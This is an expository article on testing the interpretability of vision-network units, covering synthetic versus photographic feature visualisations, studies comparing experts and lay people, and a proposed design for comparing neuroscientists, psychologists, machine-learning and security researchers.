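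Pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute would be useful for testing whether people can predict a unit's responses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, 2026) describes such pairs, made from synthetic images of birds and everyday scenes. Its method measures whether a feature matched to the attribute changes in the expected direction, and does not involve participants. If people could choose which pairs to run through the network before making their predictions, their scores would also reflect how well they choose experiments.

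### The case for synthetic images

Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did, but Borowski and colleagues found that people who saw them did far better than people who saw no reference images. Photographs are therefore the better choice if only one kind is used, but researchers such as Olah recommend using both. In the covering task, people did no better with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images than with either kind alone. This is some evidence against using both, although the mixture contained fewer photographs than the set of photographs alone, and the task left little room for improvement.

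Many researchers use synthetic images mainly to form hypotheses, which these tests do not measure. A participant who misreads a picture in a forced-choice trial gets the answer wrong, but a researcher can check the same idea with drawings, tuning curves and ablations. A picture that suggests the right idea only one time in three is still useful if later experiments rule out the wrong ones. The work on curve detectors followed this pattern, starting from optimised images that showed curves where many of the top photographs showed clocks. Geirhos and colleagues, who proved how little a perfect visualisation can guarantee, also accept this exploratory use.

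People who can tell whether a unit responds to curves or to clocks are unlikely to score better on forced-choice tests with ordinary photographs, because either idea would usually lead to the correct choice. A fairer test would separate features that normally appear together, for example by asking whether the unit responds more to a clock with a square face or to the curved handle of a jug. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, people who have seen them should do better on these trials than people who have seen only photographs.

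The InceptionV1 results on how people use synthetic images also come from only one way of making the images, the 2017 method that Geirhos and colleagues tested. A later method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at its value for a typical photograph, and changes only how the waves line up, so it cannot produce strong fine speckle. Colin and colleagues made the synthetic images for their pointing and describing tasks with MACO, but they always showed them with photographs and heatmaps, so their results do not show how much MACO contributed.

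*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) sorts the activities in each channel and adjusts the image until the sorted list resembles the one for real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's response. Suppose a channel that responds to ears has activities of 0, 0, 0 and 9 at four positions in a photograph with one ear. An image with an ear at every position gives 9, 9, 9 and 9. Maximising the average therefore tends to fill the picture with ears, while matching the sorted list favours a single ear. The ear can be anywhere, because sorting discards position. For units in the middle of a network, VITAL also weights each activity by its estimated contribution to the unit's response, so that grass behind a dog doesn't appear in the picture merely because it appears in the photographs.

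In a user study and on several automated measures, Görgün and colleagues found VITAL's images easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including MACO. But VITAL copies its statistics from photographs that already excite the unit, so something can appear in an image because it was common in those photographs. If the estimated contributions are wrong, the image will repeat the accidental associations that synthetic images are supposed to remove. Photographs are also harder to improve on than earlier synthetic images. To show that VITAL's images add anything, researchers would have to compare people who see them alongside the source photographs with people who see only the photographs.

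## How people from different disciplines compare at interpretation

Most participants in the prediction experiments were online recruits with no particular training, so their scores show how well people in general can predict a unit, but not whether a neuroscientist, a psychologist, a machine-learning researcher or a security analyst would explain it better. No published study appears to have given people from these disciplines the same units to investigate and compared the results. The closest to a direct comparison is an analysis of ten people in the appendix of a paper on a different topic.

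### Six neuroscientists and four machine-learning researchers

The first forced-choice experiment by Borowski and colleagues had ten participants. Six were computational neuroscientists, and four worked on computer vision or machine learning. The two groups had very similar scores with synthetic images, with photographs and with no reference images, though the paper reports no significance test for this comparison. Borowski and colleagues had thought the neuroscientists might do better, because many of them would know the synthetic images that strongly excite neurons in monkeys and rodents.

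In groups this small, similar scores are weak evidence of equal ability. With synthetic images, the ten participants averaged 82%, and two standard errors came to 4 points. The scores of individuals therefore had a standard deviation of about 2 × √10, or 6.3 points. For groups of six and four, the standard error of the difference is

$$6.3\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{4}}\approx 4.1$$

This gives a margin of error of about 9 points for synthetic images and about 5 points for photographs. The experiment is some evidence against a very large advantage for either group, but it could easily have missed a 5-point advantage with synthetic images.

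Skill may also make little difference on this task. Each participant completed 45 main trials with each kind of reference image. If all ten participants had the same 82% chance of answering each trial correctly, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, close to the observed 6.3. So there is little sign that the participants differed in ability, whatever their training. Perhaps training doesn't matter for interpreting units, but it is at least as likely that choosing between two photographs doesn't measure the relevant skill.

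The six neuroscientists were also unusual because everyone in the experiment had to know convolutional networks already, so the result doesn't show how neuroscientists who have only worked on brains would perform.

### Experts and lay people

Borowski and colleagues' second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people. The experts had to be familiar with convolutional networks or have worked with them, and most also knew about feature visualisation. The lay people saw the same images but received a simpler explanation, which described the reference images as a computer program's "favorite images". The researchers expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

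They also divided the experts by experience. One knew convolutional networks but not feature visualisation, six had heard or read about feature visualisation, and three had used it. With synthetic images, scores fell with experience in the first experiment and rose with experience in the second. Such a reversal can easily happen by chance in groups this small.

The feedback after each trial may have let the lay people catch up, since they in particular said it helped them find new strategies. Any advantage experts had at the start could have disappeared after a few dozen trials. Comparing the groups on their earliest trials would show whether this happened.

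In their covering task, Zimmermann and colleagues used "expert" much more narrowly, to mean the paper's two first authors. Each answered 18 trials for each of ten image sets under all five conditions, or 900 trials, while each online participant saw one image set under one condition. The two experts were meant to provide an upper limit on human performance, because they understood the task and were certain to try hard. They scored 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, but this could come from knowing the design, from practice or from effort, so it can't be attributed to their discipline.

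| Experiment | Experts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 6 computational neuroscientists | 4 vision or machine-learning researchers | Very similar scores, no test reported |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 10 people who knew convolutional networks | 13 lay people | No significant difference |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 2 people who designed the task | Online participants | Experts 1 to 6 points higher |

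Borowski and colleagues suggested that future studies could use large groups of lay people instead of selected experts, and Zimmermann and colleagues cited the result in support of recruiting participants online. Using lay people is reasonable for measuring how informative a set of images is, but it means that the much larger later studies provide little evidence about expertise. Participants also didn't choose the next stimulus, which is the step where a neuroscientist's training should help most.

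### Two projects that came close

Two other projects had some of the ingredients for a comparison. One is a master's thesis from the laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, who helped develop XDream. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, rebuilt OpenAI's Microscope for the 2,560 units in a late layer of CLIP's image network, so that anyone can browse each unit's top photographs and synthetic images. Bocini then studied ten highly selective units, for things such as fire, sailing boats and puppies, and gave each unit four scores from 0 to 1:

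- selectivity for the concept
- the effect on the network's output of removing the unit or doubling its activity
- the stability of its response when noise or other distortions altered the photographs
- how often people recognised the concept in images that strongly excite the unit

For the last score, 110 people recruited online typed two nouns to name the main thing they saw in each image. All ten units had almost perfect selectivity, but the human score ranged from 0.20 for the puppy unit to 0.87 for the fire unit. One unit responds to Donald Trump. People recognised him in about 65% of the distorted photographs and none of the synthetic images, although the synthetic images excited the unit most.

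The thesis does not compare disciplines. It reports the participants' age, gender, education and country, but not their field. Its task was also easier than interpretation, because participants only named what was in an image and did not have to work out what a unit responds to. Still, the results suggest that knowing the subject of the images could matter, and for some units it may help more than knowing about neurons or networks. For example, the unit for the Arabic alphabet had a human score of only 0.25. Someone who reads Arabic would probably name the script, while someone else might type "writing" or "pattern".

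The other project, MentaLeap, received funding in 2023 to bring neuroscientists, AI researchers and cybersecurity experts together to reverse-engineer neural networks. Yona's *Sustaining and Scaling a Grassroots Research Collective for Neural Network Interpretability* almost certainly describes the same group. Yona does not use the name, but the three disciplines and a $40,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund match. The group, based in Israel, grew in three years from a small reading group to more than 500 members and held more than 40 reading sessions.

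Yona lists three papers by members, all about language models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why these models often fail when asked to repeat a single word many times. It links the failure to "attention sinks", the unusually high attention scores that the first token of a text receives. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) multiplies weak signals inside a model before feeding them back to it, so that the model can describe them in words. The third paper is about when a reasoning model can stop early.

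Yona mentions no experiment that compares members from different disciplines. The papers don't provide that comparison either, because nobody knows what a group of the same size with only AI researchers would have produced. MentaLeap is evidence that people from the three fields want to work together and can publish, but it doesn't show that mixing disciplines makes them better at interpretation.

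### What brain imaging adds

A 2021 brain imaging study by Ratan Murty and colleagues offers less direct evidence. They built network models that predict how strongly the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area and the extrastriate body area respond to new images. The models made better predictions than experts on the visual system.

The experts' verbal accounts held up well, however. When the researchers searched for images that the models predicted would excite each area most, they found clear examples of faces, places and bodies, as neuroscientists had long described. Someone can therefore correctly describe what an area prefers and still predict its responses to individual images less precisely than a fitted model. The models also had the advantage of being fitted to measurements from these areas. The study had no group of machine-learning researchers, so it can't show how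 they differ from neuroscientists. It does suggest that a test should score written accounts and numerical predictions separately.

To study disagreement among researchers in the same field, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams analyse the same functional MRI data from 108 people and test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps. On average, about 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the data supported a hypothesis. Some teams reached different conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar.

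If 20% of teams are in the minority on a hypothesis, two teams drawn at random will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). So if a neuroscientist and a machine-learning researcher disagree about a unit, their training may not be the reason, because two neuroscientists might also have disagreed. A comparison between disciplines needs enough people from each to measure the disagreement within it. The study of 70 teams also had no known correct answer, so it measures how much conclusions vary but not which teams were right.

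### Different questions about the same unit

Equally skilled people from two disciplines might explain the same network differently because they want different things from an explanation. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko argued in 2022 that AI researchers and neuroscientists mean different things by "interpretability". In AI research, they wrote, interpreting a network usually means finding out how its parts contribute to its output, while in neuroscience it means matching those parts to something in the brain, such as an area or a known process like feedback.

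Suppose removing a unit makes a network miss most faces. That result is useful to an AI researcher whether or not any brain contains a similar unit. Given the same measurements, a neuroscientist who wants a model of the fusiform face area may consider the unit uninterpretable until its responses match those of real neurons. Kar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of interpretability can develop in parallel, even though they share tools such as stimulus optimisation.

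The table shows how people from four disciplines might approach a curve detector. The questions are examples, and many researchers would ask more than one of them.

| Discipline | A likely question about a curve detector | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Does it behave like the curvature-tuned neurons in V4? | The same shapes shown to the network and a monkey |
| Psychology | Do people and the network confuse the same shapes? | Matching errors in a recognition task |
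| Machine learning | Which units does it depend on, and what fails without it? | Weights and ablations |
| Security | What small change to an image would trigger or silence it? | An altered image that causes a mistake |

In the repeated-word paper, Yona and colleagues treat the failure as a security vulnerability because it lets users push a model away from its intended behaviour. They then look for the mechanism behind it, which is the machine-learning question. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, written by a neuroscientist, expresses the hope that these techniques can extract scientific facts from trained models, especially facts about brains. That goal requires a feature that is true of the world outside the network, which a security analyst may not need.

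In a 2021 article on forms of explanation in neuroscience and AI, Jessica Thompson makes the philosophical argument that many disputes over whether networks are good models of the brain are disputes about what would count as progress. Researchers first have to say which phenomenon they want to explain and what would make an explanation of it valid. The same holds for a contest between disciplines, because judges asked only to pick the "better" account will partly be voting for the kind of explanation their own field prefers.

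These preferences are also shifting. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, neuroscientists have become more concerned with prediction, and machine learning researchers with causes. Neuroscientists now rank models of the brain on how well they predict recordings, while interpretability researchers trace circuits. The essay warns that good predictions can rest on accidental correlations. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might use headaches to help predict which patients will improve. But treating the headaches with a painkiller wouldn't change the improvement, because L-DOPA works by raising dopamine. A causal account has to keep predicting correctly after such an intervention.

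An essay in The Transmitter gives a reason to doubt that neuroscientists would have an advantage, which is that their standard tools can fail in both neuroscience and machine learning. In the worst case, the number of ablations needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and even 20 units have more than a million possible subsets. Interventions can also lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and a simplified description of a population's activity can fail on new data. The essay says that machine-learning researchers have recognised these problems while most neuroscientists have not. If that's right, a neuroscientist may have more experience with the tools but too much confidence in them. However, this is one writer's judgement of two large fields, and the essay supports it with results about the tools, not measurements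 of how researchers use them.

Many people belong to both neuroscience and AI. David Sussillo, interviewed in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has an appointment at Stanford. Careers like his already combine the two fields, which the interview's introduction describes as having taken divergent paths that might still meet. An experiment that sorted people by job title could put him in either group.

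### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison would ask every participant the same question, such as what a unit responds to and how the network's output would change if that unit were removed. Participants would study the same units for the same number of hours, after enough practice with the software that prior programming experience wouldn't decide the result. They should be free to choose their own stimuli.

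The experimenters need to know the correct interpretation of some of the units. They could build these units by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for their artificial curve detectors, and place them in a larger network. They should also include units that respond to arbitrary mixtures of patterns and let participants answer "no clear feature", so that a confident interpretation of such a unit counts as an error. Famous networks are unsuitable because an interpretability researcher may remember what a unit in InceptionV1 does. Researchers from each discipline should help design the units, because a test full of orientation-tuned units would favour people who have spent years measuring orientation tuning.

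Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a public puzzle in which the trading firm gave everyone a complete network, including its weights, and asked what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input, so trying random inputs revealed very little, and at first the designers weren't sure anyone could solve it. A puzzle like this could help compare disciplines because it has a known answer and gives everyone the same information. But its difficulty needs testing in advance, because it can't distinguish between disciplines if everybody or nobody solves it. Public puzzles also attract volunteers who already enjoy this kind of work, so the solvers would not be typical of their fields.

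Scoring should depend on how accurately people predict the unit's responses to new images, not on how convincing an account sounds. Each participant would write an account of what the unit responds to and then make these predictions. The images would include ordinary photographs, images that separate similar explanations, and photographs that fit a likely description but do not excite the unit. A second person, who has read only the written account, would make the same predictions. If the participant predicts well and the reader does not, the participant has learned something that the account does not convey. The readers should come from all the disciplines, because people in one field may use terms that outsiders misread.

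The experimenters also have to separate the effect of training from the effect of tools. Suppose they give half of each group photographs and optimised images, and the other half drawings and tuning curves, with these invented results:

| Correct predictions | Photographs and optimised images | Drawings and tuning curves |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | 70% | 80% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 70% | 80% |

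Here the choice of tool changes scores by 10 points, and training has no effect. If each group had used only its own field's usual tools, the neuroscientists might have scored 80% and the machine-learning researchers 70%, and the difference would have looked like an effect of training. If the machine-learning researchers had scored only 72% with drawings, that would mean the neuroscientists' training helped them use that tool.

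Olah's group made good use of tuning curves in studying curve detectors after Wandell pressed for them, which fits the idea that neuroscience's tools can help people who weren't trained in neuroscience. This is only one case, and nobody knows what a group of neuroscientists would have found in the same units.

The number of participants depends on how much individuals vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two disciplines, each needs about

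$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. With the 6.3 points from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 25 people per discipline. Scores would probably vary more if people designed their own experiments, and doubling the standard deviation raises the number to about 100. Testing whether a tool helps one discipline 5 points more than the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall difference of 5 points. A study that included all four disciplines would therefore be expensive, which may be part of the reason that nobody seems to have run one.

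Even in a large study, the participants would have chosen their own careers. Neuroscientists may differ from machine-learning researchers in age, patience or programming skill, any of which could affect the scores. The experimenters should record each participant's years of experience in each field instead of a single label, which would also solve the problem of how to classify someone like Sussillo. A smaller experiment could test the effect of training more directly. Experimenters would recruit students with no background in either field, teach a random half how neuroscientists design stimuli and rule out explanations, and give the other half an equally long course in machine learning. Both halves would then investigate the same units with the same tools. Because the assignment was random, any difference too large to be due to chance would have to come from what the students had learned.
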